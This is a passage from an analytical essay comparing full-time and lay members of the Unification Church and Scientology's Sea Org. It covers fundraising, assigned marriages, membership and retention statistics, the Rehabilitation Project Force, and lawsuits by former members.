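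At that rate, one fundraiser brought in about $50,000 a year for little or no pay. A believer who earned $15,000 in an outside job and gave a tenth of it would have contributed $1,500, so the church would have needed about 33 such believers to replace one fundraiser. In other groups, lay followers' wages often support the full-time members. Because the Unification Church's full-time members were supported by money from the public, its leaders had little financial reason to cultivate a lay following.

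Barker says team membership could become a way of life for ten years or more. This was not typical, since most converts left quickly.

The work was exhausting and occasionally illegal. Phillips mentions being arrested for selling without a permit. Some members took on tasks that better fit the definition of an operative. One former member told Barker that she was told to sew money into her petticoat, and another said he had carried a suitcase of banknotes through customs. Barker also heard of members who entered sham marriages to get visas for others. Nobody knows how many people were asked to do such things or how many refused, so these stories show that the church could find operatives but not how easily it found them.

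Other assignments were political. In *Reverse Missionizing*, Shupe and Bromley (1980) conclude that the church kept a group of members in Washington in the mid-1970s to lobby Congress. Former members testified under oath that each lobbyist had particular congressmen to visit and filed daily reports on every contact. Church leaders denied this to Shupe and Bromley. According to *Turning Points*, the church also had 610 people fast for three days on the Capitol steps during the Watergate crisis. Few lay followers could have left their jobs at short notice to take part.

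### Assigned marriages

Moon had authority over where members lived, what work they did and whom they married. At an engagement ceremony called a matching, unmarried members gathered in a large room with men on one side and women on the other. Moon picked out a man and a woman, who stepped outside to decide whether to accept the match. Most accepted, Barker reports, though they might have met only hours before the wedding and might not share a language. Leaders also decided when a couple could consummate the marriage. In the 1970s, Moon expected mothers to leave their children with minders and return to fundraising or missionary work. Many did, and some later regretted it.

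In *"Moonies" Get Married* (1986), the American psychiatrist Marc Galanter followed up 305 longtime Unification Church members three years after they were engaged. He found that 95 percent were still active in the church and 85 percent had married the partner chosen for them.

These figures may be too high. Langone, in *Research on Destructive Cults*, points out that everyone cooperated with Galanter's earlier study of engaged members, which took place at a meeting the church had organized, but only 66 percent completed the mailed follow-up questionnaire. If the 305 were only the people who replied, about 157 others did not. If all of those had left, the share still active would be 63 percent. People who have left a church may well be less inclined to fill in a questionnaire about it, though some active members were presumably also too busy fundraising to reply.

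Even 63 percent would be high for such an unusual demand, but it is unclear how much of this was obedience. Members believed that a marriage blessed by Moon would free their children from original sin, so most of those in the room wanted to be matched. They came because they agreed with the doctrine. If they obeyed at all, it was in accepting a stranger as a partner, and they were allowed to refuse the partner.

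Galanter found that the married members scored below the general population on psychological well-being, and that those who went against the church's expectations were even more distressed. He concluded that close ties to the group offset some of the distress of these marriages and helped explain why members complied. That is plausible, but distress may also have led some members to go against expectations, since an unhappy member has more reason to turn down a match. Married members who wanted to leave the church might also have had to leave their spouse.

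### Home members and associates

Home members were lay followers who accepted the church's teaching, and they could be nearly as numerous as full-time members. Hendricks recalls that the center in Durham, New Hampshire, had 21 full-time members and 19 home members in the summer of 1973. Associates had looser ties, such as sympathy with the church's aims or an occasional visit, and are much harder to count. It is unclear from most published totals which of these groups they include.

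Sexton's (1984) *Tuna-fishing Messiah*, a review of Eileen Barker's book *The Making of a Moonie*, gives the number of full-time members in Britain and America. Christianity Today's *The Unification Church Aims a Major Public Relations Effort at Christian Leaders* compares the church's own totals in 1985 with those of the American sociologist David Bromley and the Japanese defector Yoshikazu Soejima.

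| Country and date | Lower count | Church's claim |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1984–85 | About 2,000 full-time members (Sexton); 3,500 members (Bromley) | 40,000 to 45,000 |
| Britain, 1984 | Just over 500 full-time members (Sexton) | Not given |
| Japan, 1985 | 8,000 members (Soejima) | 300,000 |

The church's American total is more than eleven times Bromley's, which makes sense only if the church counted associates generously or kept counting people who had left. Opponents had their own reasons to prefer large numbers. In *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, Barker (2011) describes saying on the radio that Britain had fewer than 150 members. Many indignant listeners contacted the station, including the head of an anti-cult group who said he knew of hundreds of people who had joined. Both could have been right if most of those who joined had left. Barker's figure of fewer than 150 must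 come from a different date than her main survey, since Field records that 224 British members completed her questionnaire in 1978 and 1979.

Moon did try to build a lay membership. He wanted 30,000 core members in America, and at first asked each member to recruit one person a month, or 84 over seven years. Few could keep that up. From 1978 to 1982 he promoted a plan called Home Church, in which each member instead took responsibility for 360 households. Members offered to mow lawns or clean windows, and hoped people would join without moving into a center.

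*Turning Points* counts the plan as a failure. Many of the full-time members who were supposed to create a lay following were recent converts themselves and, without the support of life in a center, could not lead a congregation of neighbors. The church also kept reassigning them to newspapers, fishing companies and fundraising teams. It was ambivalent about home membership to begin with. In 1981 it brought back 120-day training programs for recruits, and later it gave up local work for traveling teams of evangelists.

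### How many joined and how many stayed

Barker's research began when a young church member, a Cambridge graduate, asked her to study the movement. He was worried that another sociologist would lecture on it using only the press and one hostile former member. Barker and the church took about two years to agree on terms. She insisted on outside funding and on a complete list of British members, from which she could choose interviewees at random. The church feared that the list might reach "deprogrammers," whom parents paid to kidnap members and talk them out of their beliefs. The two sides compromised on a list of all British members that gave their dates of birth and joining but not their full names.

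The interviews usually lasted eight hours or more, and Barker also lived in church centers for days or weeks at a time. This design avoided the worst problem of cooperative research, which is that leaders choose whom the researcher meets, but members could still be guarded in what they said.

Barker then tracked 1,017 people who attended a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. About 10 percent became full-time members for more than a week. Half of them had left after one year, and 4 percent of the original guests were still full-time members after two years. Some secondary accounts say that 8 percent joined, but Barker gives 10 percent when she cites her book. In her earlier article, she says only that most joiners left within two years, which is consistent with these figures.

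About 102 of the 1,017 workshop guests became full-time members, of whom about 51 remained after one year and about 41 after two. The church therefore gained one full-time member who lasted two years for about every 25 guests. The guests were already a select group, because they had agreed to spend a weekend or longer with a religious movement that many newspapers accused of brainwashing.

Galanter got nearly the same results from a study of 104 workshop guests in the United States, published in 1980. The two researchers worked independently in different countries, so it is unlikely that the British workshops were unusually ineffective.

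Barker concluded that the church's methods were neither irresistible nor irreversible. Her figures support this, but they don't show that the workshops had no effect on the people who joined, some of whom might never have thought of giving up their jobs otherwise. Sexton describes hosts who never left guests alone and flattered them constantly, and reports that 18 percent of American members had not known whose church it was until after they joined. Deception may have raised both the number who joined and the number who soon left.

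Roughly half of those who joined as full-time members left within a year. Only about 20 percent of the remainder left in the second year, although rounding makes the latter figure uncertain. People who were still members after two years might stay for a long time.

This also explains why the church looked so much more stable from inside. Suppose that 100 people join every year. Fifty leave during the first year, after six months on average, ten leave in the middle of the second, and forty serve for ten years. The church will then have about 440 members at any time, 400 of whom will serve ten years. Almost everyone a visitor met would be a long-term member, while the parents of a new member would have an even chance of seeing their child leave within the year.

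Galanter's 95 percent and Barker's 4 percent are compatible because he followed people who had already been members for years when he first met them, while she followed all newcomers.

Members could also leave full-time work without losing their faith. Barker's 4 percent leaves out anyone who went back to a job but remained a home member. In *Unification Church ("Moonie") dropouts* (1983), Galanter studied 66 people who had left the church altogether. Twenty-three of them reported serious emotional problems after leaving. An average of 3.8 years after leaving, the 66 had apparently settled into stable lives, and most still thought well of the church and its beliefs. Those who had been deprogrammed were more hostile, and had themselves coerced other members to leave. The deprogramming may have caused this, or hostile leavers may have been more willing to describe their exit as deprogramming.

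It is less clear what distinguished the people who joined. Galanter and his colleagues surveyed 237 American members for an earlier paper, *The "Moonies"* (1979), and the members reported having felt much more distress before conversion than afterward. Snow and Phillips's objection that converts learn to see their old lives as unhappy applies to these memories. Barker compared British members with similar non-members and found little sign of special suggestibility or mental disturbance. Sexton notes that many came from happy families but had gone through a dip in happiness or confidence later than most people do. Both studies could be describing a bad year or two in a mostly comfortable life.

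### Families with jobs

Moon controlled marriage more closely than any other part of members' lives, and it did more than anything else to end their full-time life in the church. On July 1, 1982, he married 2,075 couples at Madison Square Garden in New York. *Turning Points* says that the wedding turned a movement of mostly single people into one of married people almost overnight. Leaders tried to limit the disruption through long engagements and separations, evangelizing missions for one spouse, usually the wife, and round-the-clock nurseries. But couples soon worried about money and schools. Some members rejected their assigned partners and left, while others accepted them and took ordinary jobs.

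According to Barker, from the late 1980s Western members were more likely to live in their own homes than in a center or a van. Only a few now work for the movement full-time, and those who do are likely to be paid competitively.

Membership does not seem to have fallen. Hendricks says that American membership leveled off at 2,000 to 2,500 families, or perhaps 4,000 to 5,000 adults. Barker, citing figures from a church conference, reports that 5,663 people attended worship in the United States and Canada in January 2014. Both numbers are higher than Bromley's 3,500 for 1985, though they may include people he would not have counted.

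However, the amount of work the church could call on fell steeply. Replacing 2,000 full-time members who each gave 80 hours a week would take 32,000 lay members giving five hours each. An easier life kept more people in touch with the church, but their work did not come close to making up for the lost hours.

Obedience weakened as well. Responsibility for matching couples passed from Moon to senior leaders, then to parents, and more recently to the couples themselves. Barker found that around 90 percent of the first group of children born to these marriages left the movement, although the church regarded them as born without original sin. Some second-generation adults accept little of the teaching but like to see the friends they grew up with. Reformers in the church complained that older members, by contrast, were so used to following decisions from above that they found it hard to innovate.

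It is hard to say how much of this came from leaving the full-time role. The members were also fifteen or twenty years older, and parents of young children in any religion are less free to sleep in a van. The older members' habits suggest that years of taking orders had a lasting effect on some of them, though these are also the people who stayed when others left.

Leaving had also become harder for them. A 22-year-old fundraiser could go home to her parents, but by their fifties and sixties, many early converts had given the church their savings and decades of unpaid work, and had neither a pension nor health insurance. Some had children who had left the church and resented having to support them.

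### Sellers and donors in Japan

Most of the church's money came from Japan. According to Christianity Today, Soejima, who had edited the church's newspaper in Tokyo, said in the mid-1980s that Japanese members had sent at least $800,000 to the United States over nine years. The Washington Post article that Barker quotes gives the figure as $800 million, citing a former high-ranking Japanese member. The smaller figure is almost certainly a misprint, since two American fundraisers could have collected $800,000 in less than nine years.

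The Japanese church divided the work of raising this money between full-time members, who sold goods, and lay believers, who bought them along with many people who never joined. The full-time members, called *kenshin* from a word for dedicating oneself, also recruited new members. They sold ginseng, marble vases and miniature pagodas, often to people worried about illness or family troubles, and told customers that the goods would appease their ancestors' spirits.

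Barker cites a report, from a much less reliable source than her own research, that Japanese members regularly raised $4,000 a month each and more than $100 million a year in total. If both figures are right, about 2,100 sellers could have raised that total, roughly a quarter of the 8,000 members Soejima counted in 1985.

Later totals for Japan are much higher. *Geopolitical Mission Strategy*, a paper from Hokkaido University, says the church had more than 50,000 members there, and the church's figures for 2014 show 49,103 people at worship. Soejima may have counted only the active core. The church's old claim of 300,000 probably included anyone who had ever signed a form.

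Japanese courts ruled against the church over both full-time and home members. By 2003, according to research that Barker cites, civil courts had found it liable in more than ten cases about persuading people to donate, with payments of $60,000 to $500,000. *Geopolitical Mission Strategy* reports that courts had also ruled its recruiting fraudulent. A full-time seller who misled her customers could therefore be a victim herself, because recruiters had misled her into joining.

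As complaints accumulated, the church cut back on selling to strangers and pressed its own believers for donations, often for Moon's building projects. Lay followers became its main source of income in Japan, and some lost more than a *kenshin* without savings had to lose. The man who killed former prime minister Shinzo Abe in 2022 said that his mother's donations had ruined the family, and blamed Abe for supporting the church. Such losses don't necessarily show that lay donors tolerated more risk than full-time members, because many didn't know how much they would end up giving. Each request came separately, and the church told them that their relatives' salvation was at stake.

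The killing drew attention to a long record of complaints about the church's fundraising. According to Time, a network of Japanese lawyers has counted 34,537 complaints to bar associations and consumer centers since the 1980s. These complaints are not findings of fact, and some involve customers who were never members.

In October 2023 the Japanese government asked the Tokyo District Court to dissolve the church as a religious corporation. The court ordered the dissolution in March 2025. The church appealed, saying the court had misread the law.

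Dissolution removes the church's legal status and tax exemptions and puts its property into liquidation, but it doesn't make belief or worship illegal. It would affect full-time staff more than lay members, because staff depend on the corporation for their pay and often their housing. A lay believer with a job could go on praying at home and might even be better off.

### What followers can do in large numbers

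South Korean prosecutors have accused church leaders of getting large numbers of followers to join the conservative People Power Party before it elected a new leader in March 2023. A Seoul court approved the arrest of Hak Ja Han, Moon's widow and successor, in September 2025, during a wider investigation into bribery and political donations. Han denied wrongdoing, and the church blamed a former senior official for the dealings with politicians.

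If the accusation is true, there were too few full-time members to supply what the leaders were asking for. Each follower only had to fill in a form, pay small dues and perhaps vote. The plan could also work even if many followers disobeyed, whereas a secret crime with twelve participants can fail because of one of them. If 10,000 followers receive the request and 4,000 ignore it, the favored candidate still gains up to 6,000 votes.

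Such a plan is hard to hide because thousands of people know about it and any of them can tell a reporter. It is also hard to prove from membership lists alone. If one adult in ten belongs to a party, 10,000 of every 100,000 followers will belong to it without anyone asking them. A burst of applications from one congregation in the weeks before a deadline would be better evidence, especially alongside written instructions from its pastor.

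Barker notes that in August 2006 news reports said about 700 church members had broken into a newspaper's offices, smashed computers and attacked a reporter and a photographer. It isn't known how many of them worked for the church full-time. Someone in a crowd of that size runs less risk of punishment than someone acting alone, and needs less commitment to take part.

Signing a party membership form requires even less of followers. Moon had preached against communism for decades, and many Korean followers probably already preferred the conservative party. A follower who joined at a pastor's suggestion might also have joined if a neighbor had asked.

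## The Sea Org and public Scientologists

Most of the Unification Church's Western members moved from full-time church work to ordinary jobs within about twenty years. Scientology has kept both full-time and lay members since 1967, when its founder, L. Ron Hubbard, formed the Sea Organization, or Sea Org, from the followers who had gone to sea with him. Its members moved ashore in 1975 and set up a base in Clearwater, Florida, though most still wear vaguely naval uniforms. By 1983 they managed everything above the local churches. The Church of Scientology's *The Sea Organization the Religious Order of Scientology* lists cameramen, designers, publicists and the most senior counselors among the Sea Org's members.

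Scientology's best-documented operatives belonged to a rival department, the Guardian's Office. Federal courts convicted its leaders, including Hubbard's wife Mary Sue, in 1979 and 1980 over a scheme to infiltrate government offices and copy files on the church.

Most Scientologists never join the Sea Org. Public Scientologists, as members call them, live at home, earn their living outside the church and pay for courses and auditing. Local churches have staff who receive a wage and sign contracts for a few years at a time, like those Wallis described.

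Sea Org members and public Scientologists differ much more in how much they work for the church than in how far they have advanced in the religion. A public Scientologist who has paid for the secret upper levels may have a higher spiritual rank than the Sea Org member who cooks her meals in Clearwater. J. Gordon Melton, an American scholar of religion who visited Sea Org bases in 2000, met longtime members who had never learned to audit anyone.

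### From a meeting to a post

Melton found that recruitment usually begins with a talk in a Scientology building. A Sea Org member describes the work and invites interested listeners to sign a short document committing themselves to the order "for the next billion years." The number makes some sense to people who believe they have lived before and will live again. Signing has little practical effect. Melton spoke to members who had waited three years before taking the next step, and one who had waited six. A count of signed contracts would therefore include many people who never worked for the order.

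Recruits who continue must first resolve anything that might hold them back. Local staff, for example, have to finish their current tasks. They then move to a large base and enter a trial period called the Estates Project Force. Pentikäinen, Redhardt and York describe the daily schedule in *The Church of Scientology's Rehabilitation Project Force* as eight hours of physical work and five hours of study on the order's history, purpose and rules. The trial period lasts a few weeks for most people and several months for some. The work gets recruits used to long days, and it lets people who dislike the life find out before the church has spent much on training them.

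At the end, the recruit and the church each decide whether to go ahead. New members then take an oath of eighteen promises, repeating it sentence by sentence, and reaffirm it every August 12. They promise to defend the order, to keep trying until things go right, and to carry out "Command Intention," which means the policies that senior leaders set.

The church then assigns each member a job and housing. Single people sleep in dormitories, and couples have modest apartments. Members eat together, and the church provides uniforms and medical care. They may ask for a different job, but only if they finish their work and find someone to replace them.

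Accounts of the hours differ greatly. Melton describes a full working day from Monday to Friday plus several hours of study, a Saturday spent repairing buildings or gardening, and work for half of Sunday. That comes to perhaps 52 hours a week, not counting study. Marc and Claire Headley, who served until 2005, each worked more than 100 hours a week for a weekly allowance of $50, according to O'Scannlain (2012) in *Claire Headley v. Church of Scientology*, the appeals court's opinion in a lawsuit the couple lost. That is less than 50 cents an hour, besides room and board. Kent (2003), in *Scientology and the European Human Rights Debate*, says that $50 is the standard allowance and that members often get far less.

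Part of the gap may come from where people worked. The Headleys served mostly at Gold Base, the international headquarters in the California desert, where senior executives were nearby. Melton visited large service centers and mentioned occasional overnight shifts before big events. He also talked to members with the church's cooperation, and members introduced to a visitor by their superiors are unlikely to complain about their hours.

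Sea Org members may marry only other members, and sex outside marriage is a serious offense. Staff of the Religious Technology Center, which guards the correct practice of Scientology, may marry only each other. In 2004, officials told Claire Headley to leave her post there or divorce her husband, Marc, who worked for a different part of the church. She considered divorcing him and pleaded to keep her job, but eventually gave up the post.

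The Sea Org's rules on children have tightened. From 1986, a couple who had a child went to work at a local church until the child was six, and in 1990 the Church of Scientology raised that age to ten. According to the appeals court, by the Headleys' time a member who chose to have a child had to leave the order. Claire testified that she had two abortions in the mid-1990s. She said she was told before the first that refusing would mean manual labor and confessions, and before the second that there would be "consequences."

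Melton had looked into earlier allegations of this kind and found nothing to confirm them. He reasoned that if the order had ever required abortions, there would be documents showing it. But a supervisor can pressure a pregnant woman to have an abortion without a written policy requiring it, and the written policy on children gave supervisors a reason to do so.

### How many people belong to each layer

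Melton put the Sea Org at about 7,000 members in the summer of 2000. Pentikäinen and colleagues, who did their interviews over the following year, give about 5,800. The Church of Scientology says "more than five thousand." These figures aren't good evidence of a decline, because they probably all came from the church, and "more than five thousand" is consistent with 7,000.

Estimates of the number of public Scientologists vary far more. Pentikäinen and colleagues say that the Sea Org makes up less than 1 percent of all Scientologists, which implies a total of more than 580,000. Census and survey figures are far lower. In 2011, about 2,400 people in England and Wales and about 2,200 in Australia gave Scientology as their religion. The American Religious Identification Survey estimated that the United States had 55,000 adult Scientologists in 2001 and 25,000 in 2008.

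The American figures are unreliable because they are based on roughly thirteen Scientologists in 2001 and six in 2008, out of a little over 50,000 adults surveyed each time. The apparent halving could easily be due to chance. Censuses avoid this problem because they try to count everyone, but some people skip the question on religion, and others give a religion they no longer practice.

The Sea Org's share of the movement depends almost entirely on which figure for total membership one accepts. The table is based on the probably generous assumption that as many Scientologists live outside the United States as in it.

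| Scientologists worldwide | Share if the Sea Org has 5,000 | Share if it has 7,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 580,000 (implied by Pentikäinen and colleagues) | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| 110,000 (twice the 2001 American estimate) | 4.5% | 6.4% |
| 50,000 (twice the 2008 American estimate) | 10% | 14% |
| 25,000 (if half of those 50,000 are active) | 20% | 28% |

The lower rows are more believable because they start from people's own answers. They also leave out local staff, who have not been reliably counted. Full-time workers could plausibly make up a quarter or more of all active Scientologists.

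Full-time members can become a larger share of a movement even as their number falls, if public members leave faster. Suppose a movement starts with 95,000 public members and 5,000 in its full-time order. The public membership shrinks by 8 percent a year and the order by 2 percent. After twenty years, about 17,900 public members and 3,300 full-time members remain. The order has lost a third of its members, but its share of the movement has risen from 5 percent to 16 percent.

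Such a difference in rates is likely. A public Scientologist can drift away by not booking the next course and may never have to tell anyone, while a Sea Org member who leaves has to find a home, an income and new friends all at once.

But the order can't withstand a shrinking public indefinitely. It recruits largely from public members, their children and local staff, and it can't easily replace itself because its own members have to leave if they want a family. Money also gets tighter. In the example, the number of paying members for each full-time worker falls from nineteen to about five.

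### How long members stay

Many people join the Sea Org very young. Kent reports that in the early 1990s, people could become full members at fourteen, if not earlier. Marc and Claire Headley, both from Scientology families, joined in their teens, in 1989 and 1991, and served for about fifteen and fourteen years respectively. Melton mentions that a number of members' children had grown up and joined the order.

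Theories about who chooses a strict life poorly explain people who grow up in or near the Sea Org. A convert of twenty-five has had a job and friends outside Scientology and has some idea of what she is giving up, while someone who joins at fourteen has mostly known Scientologists. If the younger recruit stays for twenty years, it is hard to attribute that to an unusual taste for sacrifice, and she will have fewer places to go if she changes her mind.

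Nobody seems to have followed everyone who joined the Sea Org in a given year, as Barker did with workshop guests in London. Without such a study, the order's size is very weak evidence of how long members stay. An order of 5,000 could take in 250 people a year who stay for twenty years on average, or 1,000 a year who stay for five.

There are some hints of high turnover. Marc Headley testified that hundreds of people had left without permission during his time. If that meant 300 people over fifteen years, it would be twenty a year, or 0.4 percent of an order of 5,000. The real rate was probably a good deal higher, because he would have heard mainly about people he knew or who left his own base, and his figure excludes everyone who left with permission.

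Older Sea Org members may stay less out of devotion than because they can't afford to leave. Kent points out that the Sea Org, unlike respectable monasteries, has no pension system or retirement homes. A sixty-year-old member who has earned $50 a week since her twenties has no savings to live on if she leaves.

### The Rehabilitation Project Force

Sea Org members who break serious rules or keep failing at their jobs may go to the Rehabilitation Project Force, or RPF, which Hubbard created in January 1974. There they live apart from their colleagues, do physical work, study Hubbard's writings and confess their misdeeds, usually for a year or more. The RPF is the best available test of obedience in the Sea Org because its members accept hard, lowly work that few would have chosen. Scholars disagree sharply about whether these members could have refused.

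Accounts differ on how the Rehabilitation Project Force, the Sea Org's disciplinary program, began, though all three of those described here could be true. Stephen Kent, a Canadian sociologist, traces it to a motorcycle accident on Tenerife in late 1973, after which the injured Hubbard blamed his crew for not carrying out his orders properly. Hubbard wrote that he used to dismiss bad crew members, until the rest of the crew objected and asked him to give those members another chance. J. Gordon Melton sees the program as a more systematic version of the "Mud Box Brigade" of 1968, which sent slackers to clean the filthiest parts of the ship.

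#### Kent's reading

In *Brainwashing in Scientology's Rehabilitation Project Force (RPF)*, Kent argues that the program counts as brainwashing even for scholars who dislike the word and had said it should apply only where a group locks people up and physically mistreats them without their informed consent. Kent set out to show that the RPF did all of this and also used intense indoctrination and forced confession. Like Zablocki, he is writing about how a group keeps its members, not how it recruits them.

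The written rules were already severe. A 1977 version required participants to work for ten hours a day, study or audit for five and sleep for seven, which left two hours for meals and washing. They could move between buildings only with a guard. They received a quarter or half of normal pay and could not start a conversation with anyone outside the program. Those making good progress could spend one night a week with a spouse.

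Former participants describe worse treatment. One recalled working thirty-hour shifts with three hours off and becoming too tired to form a sentence. Three people who had held senior posts said they had to run around a tree or pole in the desert for about twelve hours a day. Several people reported seeing someone in chains in the basement of the Clearwater headquarters. Pay was about $4 or $5 a week. Those who did badly, or who found their assignment funny, went to a harsher program called the RPF's RPF, where they got no pay and at most six hours of sleep.

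Confession took up much of the remaining time. Participants held the terminals of an e-meter, a device that measures the skin's electrical response, while a questioner asked whether they had ever stolen anything or had an unkind thought about Hubbard. The questioning continued until the needle stopped reacting. Some participants confessed to crimes from past lives. Before leaving, all participants had to write a "success story" thanking Hubbard for the program.

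Kent concludes that exhaustion, isolation and confession wore people down until they took the organization's goals as their own. He also links the RPF to a 1955 booklet, a fake Soviet manual on brainwashing that he thinks Hubbard wrote. This part of the argument is weaker. The booklet does recommend degrading people until they obey, but its resemblance to a program begun nineteen years later is weak evidence of a plan, and harsh ship's discipline could have produced much the same routine.

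His own material includes an exception, a man who went through the Clearwater program and said that the schedule didn't bother him and that he got enough sleep. The man had been given light work, mostly cleaning and emptying garbage.

#### Melton's reading

Melton compares the Sea Org with monastic orders, which have always needed some way to deal with members who break their vows. The Rule of St. Benedict prescribes private warnings, then a public rebuke, then exclusion from the community, and finally corporal punishment for monks whom the earlier steps fail to correct. A Trappist might have to lie in a doorway while the other monks stepped over him on their way to dinner. On this view, the RPF is fairly generous, since it offers a way back to people whom a Catholic or Buddhist order might expel.

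By his account, a member may enter the program or leave the Sea Org after an investigation. Those who enter sign a form, read about thirty documents setting out the rules, and then choose again. Each participant has a partner of similar standing. The two audit each other, and neither can finish until the other is ready. They work eight hours a day, six days a week, often learning a trade such as carpentry, and study or audit for five hours. Participants run most of the program themselves. Graduates usually return to their old jobs, and a few have risen high in the church.

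Melton counted about 350 participants in 2000, more than half of them in Los Angeles and fewer than twenty in Copenhagen. He found no locks to keep them in. At Clearwater, the gate opened from the inside onto a city street, and he noted that three of the former members whose stories Kent uses had walked out. He thought leaving was harder at the unit near Gilman Hot Springs, where Gold Base is, because the next town was a long walk away. He accepted that some people had suffered abuses of authority, but saw no general pattern.

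Pentikäinen and colleagues reached similar conclusions and stressed that very few Scientologists ever do the program. That is true of Scientologists in general, but it understates a Sea Org member's chance of doing it. In Melton's figures, 350 of 7,000 members, or 5 percent, were in the RPF at one time. If each stayed for eighteen months, about 233 would enter every year. A member with an average risk of assignment would then have about a 40 percent chance of doing the program at least once in fifteen years. Some people go more than once, which would lower that figure, but it would still be high enough for most members to have known someone who went.

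#### How each got the evidence

Kent drew on accounts from 29 people. Twenty had been in the RPF or a forerunner of it, and he interviewed six of these and relied on affidavits, letters and court papers for the other fourteen. The remaining nine said they had seen the program. Nearly all had left Scientology, and many had told their stories for a lawsuit. Melton objected that people giving such accounts leave out whatever doesn't help the case, and that hardly any of them mention the partner they had spent most of a year with. He also accused Kent of mixing stories from the program's early days with recent ones.

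Melton interviewed more than a dozen people who were in the program and eight graduates who were still in the Sea Org. Kent replied that nobody can do such interviews ethically. The church knew who was talking to the researcher, and an unwelcome remark could have added months to a participant's time in the program. Pentikäinen and colleagues interviewed 24 people in England and Denmark under similar conditions. Two of them later left the program, and the researchers apparently did not try to find them and interview them again.

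Neither Kent nor Melton had a fair sample, because Kent heard from people who had left and Melton from people who had stayed. Kent also missed some former members who may have had the strongest complaints, because at least five he knew of had settled with the church and promised not to criticize it. Only the church has the list of assignments needed for a fairer study.

The accounts disagree partly because they describe different periods. Most of Kent's stories come from between 1974 and the early 1990s, while Melton saw the program in 2000. It may have become milder, at least in its working hours, but it became stricter in other ways. Kent cites the Danish reporter Pierre Collignon, who saw the rules in force in 2001 and found that participants could no longer see their families at all. A German member told Collignon that he had not seen his wife for eighteen months and accepted this as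 part of the game.

Location also matters, because some of Kent's most serious accounts of confinement come from Gilman Hot Springs, the one site Melton made an exception for. But others come from Clearwater, so location can't settle the argument.

Despite their different language, both scholars describe months of manual labor, daily confession or counseling, and little contact with husbands and wives. They disagree mostly about why people put up with it, and the fact that doors were unlocked doesn't settle that question. Robert Vaughn Young planned his escape from the California program for a long time and got as far as a motel in the nearby town of Hemet. Church members found him there and talked him into going back, as he told Kent, "without anyone laying a hand on me." When he tried again later, they caught him.

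Young's return is strong evidence of obedience, since he plainly didn't want to be in the program. Confinement can't explain it, because nobody locked him in the motel, but sneaking away at night doesn't fit the comparison to a monk accepting a penance either. The choice Melton describes between the RPF and leaving was real for some people, but leaving meant losing one's home and work, and often one's marriage.

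### Leaving the order

A member who wants to leave with permission goes through "routing out," which takes weeks or months of forms, ethics programs and chores. Anyone who completes it can remain a Scientologist in good standing. Like local staff who break their contracts, the member may also owe for past courses. This "freeloader debt" often runs to tens of thousands of dollars, according to Kent. A member who saved the entire $50 weekly allowance would need almost four years to reach $10,000.

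Leaving without permission is called "blowing." Other members then try to find the person and persuade him or her to come back. Those who return can expect manual labor, and those who don't may be declared suppressive, which can cut them off from relatives and friends in the church. One former member who went on every such search from Gold Base between 1996 and 2003 remembered only one case of anything like physical force, in which someone touched a man's shoulder and may have pushed him toward a car. When people did come back, a conversation was often enough to persuade them, as it was with Young.

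#### Headley v. Church of Scientology

In 2009 Marc and Claire Headley sued the church under the Trafficking Victims Protection Act, a federal law that forbids obtaining someone's labor by force, threats or serious harm, including psychological harm. They said the church had led them to believe they could not leave, or would suffer badly if they did. Gold Base had a fence, cameras, motion detectors and guards. Officials read their mail and listened to their calls. Marc said superiors had hit him three times in fifteen years.

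The trial court threw out the case because judging how a church keeps its ministers would mean judging its religion. In 2012 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit also ruled against the couple, but based its decision on the wording of the law. O'Scannlain wrote that the Headleys had to show that the church got their work *by means of* the harms they described. He found that they had worked because they believed in the work and enjoyed it. They lived off the base, had cars and phones, and traveled. Each got away on the first attempt, Marc after hearing that he was under investigation for embezzlement and Claire during a trip to an optometrist. The threat of shunning didn't count, because a church may lawfully stop associating with people who abandon it.

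The judge added that the harsh conditions had made the Headleys leave and so could hardly have made them stay. This is the least convincing part of the opinion, because the same fear of punishment can keep someone at work for ten years and then drive that person out when the punishment is about to come anyway.

*First Amendment*, a 2013 comment in the Harvard Law Review, criticizes the court for looking closely at only one possible pressure, shunning. It adds that, according to the trial court's record, the Headleys lived at Gold Base most of the time and usually needed permission or an escort to go out. After Claire left, members followed her and warned that her family's position in the church would suffer and that her co-workers would be in trouble.

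The couple's testimony is more useful than the ruling for understanding why they stayed. Marc said that he hadn't thought of himself as held against his will, and that at several points he stayed only because of Claire. Claire said she had no outside contacts or money, didn't know where to go, and didn't want to lose Marc. Each was a reason for the other to stay, which is likely for any couple in the Sea Org because the marriage rule means that a member's husband or wife is always inside.

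For about two months after leaving, when she was no longer behind a fence, Claire stayed in touch with the order to see whether she could still route out and keep her good standing. She even thought about going back to leave properly.

#### Baxter v. Miscavige

In April 2022, Gawain and Laura Baxter and Valeska Paris sued the church and its leader, David Miscavige, in Tampa. They allege that the church trafficked them as children and made them work into adulthood for little or no pay, much of it on its cruise ship, the *Freewinds*. The case depended on agreements that all three had signed as young adults in the Sea Org to take any dispute to the church's own arbitration, according to Raw Story's *Scientology loyalists will rule on allegations against church instead of a jury*.

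Judge Thomas Barber sent them there in March 2023. The plaintiffs' *Motion to Certify the Court's March 31, 2023 Order for Interlocutory Appeal* (2023) quotes him acknowledging that the alleged abuse was surprising and shocking but saying that the law appeared to leave him no choice. In October 2024 he refused to let the claims against Miscavige go ahead separately, Law360 reported.

The arbitration began in Clearwater on January 19, 2026. The fullest public account is Ortega's *Scientology complains victims bailed after 15 days of arbitration in labor-trafficking case*. Ortega is a journalist and longtime critic of Scientology, but he took most of the details from the church's court filings. The panel sat for fifteen days over three weeks and heard more than thirty witnesses. Lawyers for both sides had to stay outside the room. On February 9 the plaintiffs didn't come back. The church official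 in charge wrote to ask whether they were withdrawing and received no answer.

In April the three asked Barber to reopen the lawsuit, arguing that the arbitrators had refused to apply the trafficking law or state contract law, according to Law360's *Ex-Scientologists Say Church Arbitration Was Unfair* (2026). The church replied that it sets the rules for its arbitration, and that the plaintiffs could either return or give up. Barber declined in May, saying that the law forbids reopening the case until the arbitration is over (Minsky, *Ex-Scientologists Can't Get Stay Lifted In Trafficking Suit*, 2026).

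These rulings show that an agreement signed during membership can still bind someone years after she has left, though none of them decides whether the allegations are true. Ortega counts only three court-ordered arbitrations in the church's history. One took an afternoon in 2017. Another, brought by the former member Valerie Haney, had taken fifteen days spread over three years by November 2025 and still had no decision.

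The church says that the Baxters and Paris can finish theirs only in person, in Clearwater. All three live in Australia.

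## Commune residents and other followers of Rajneesh

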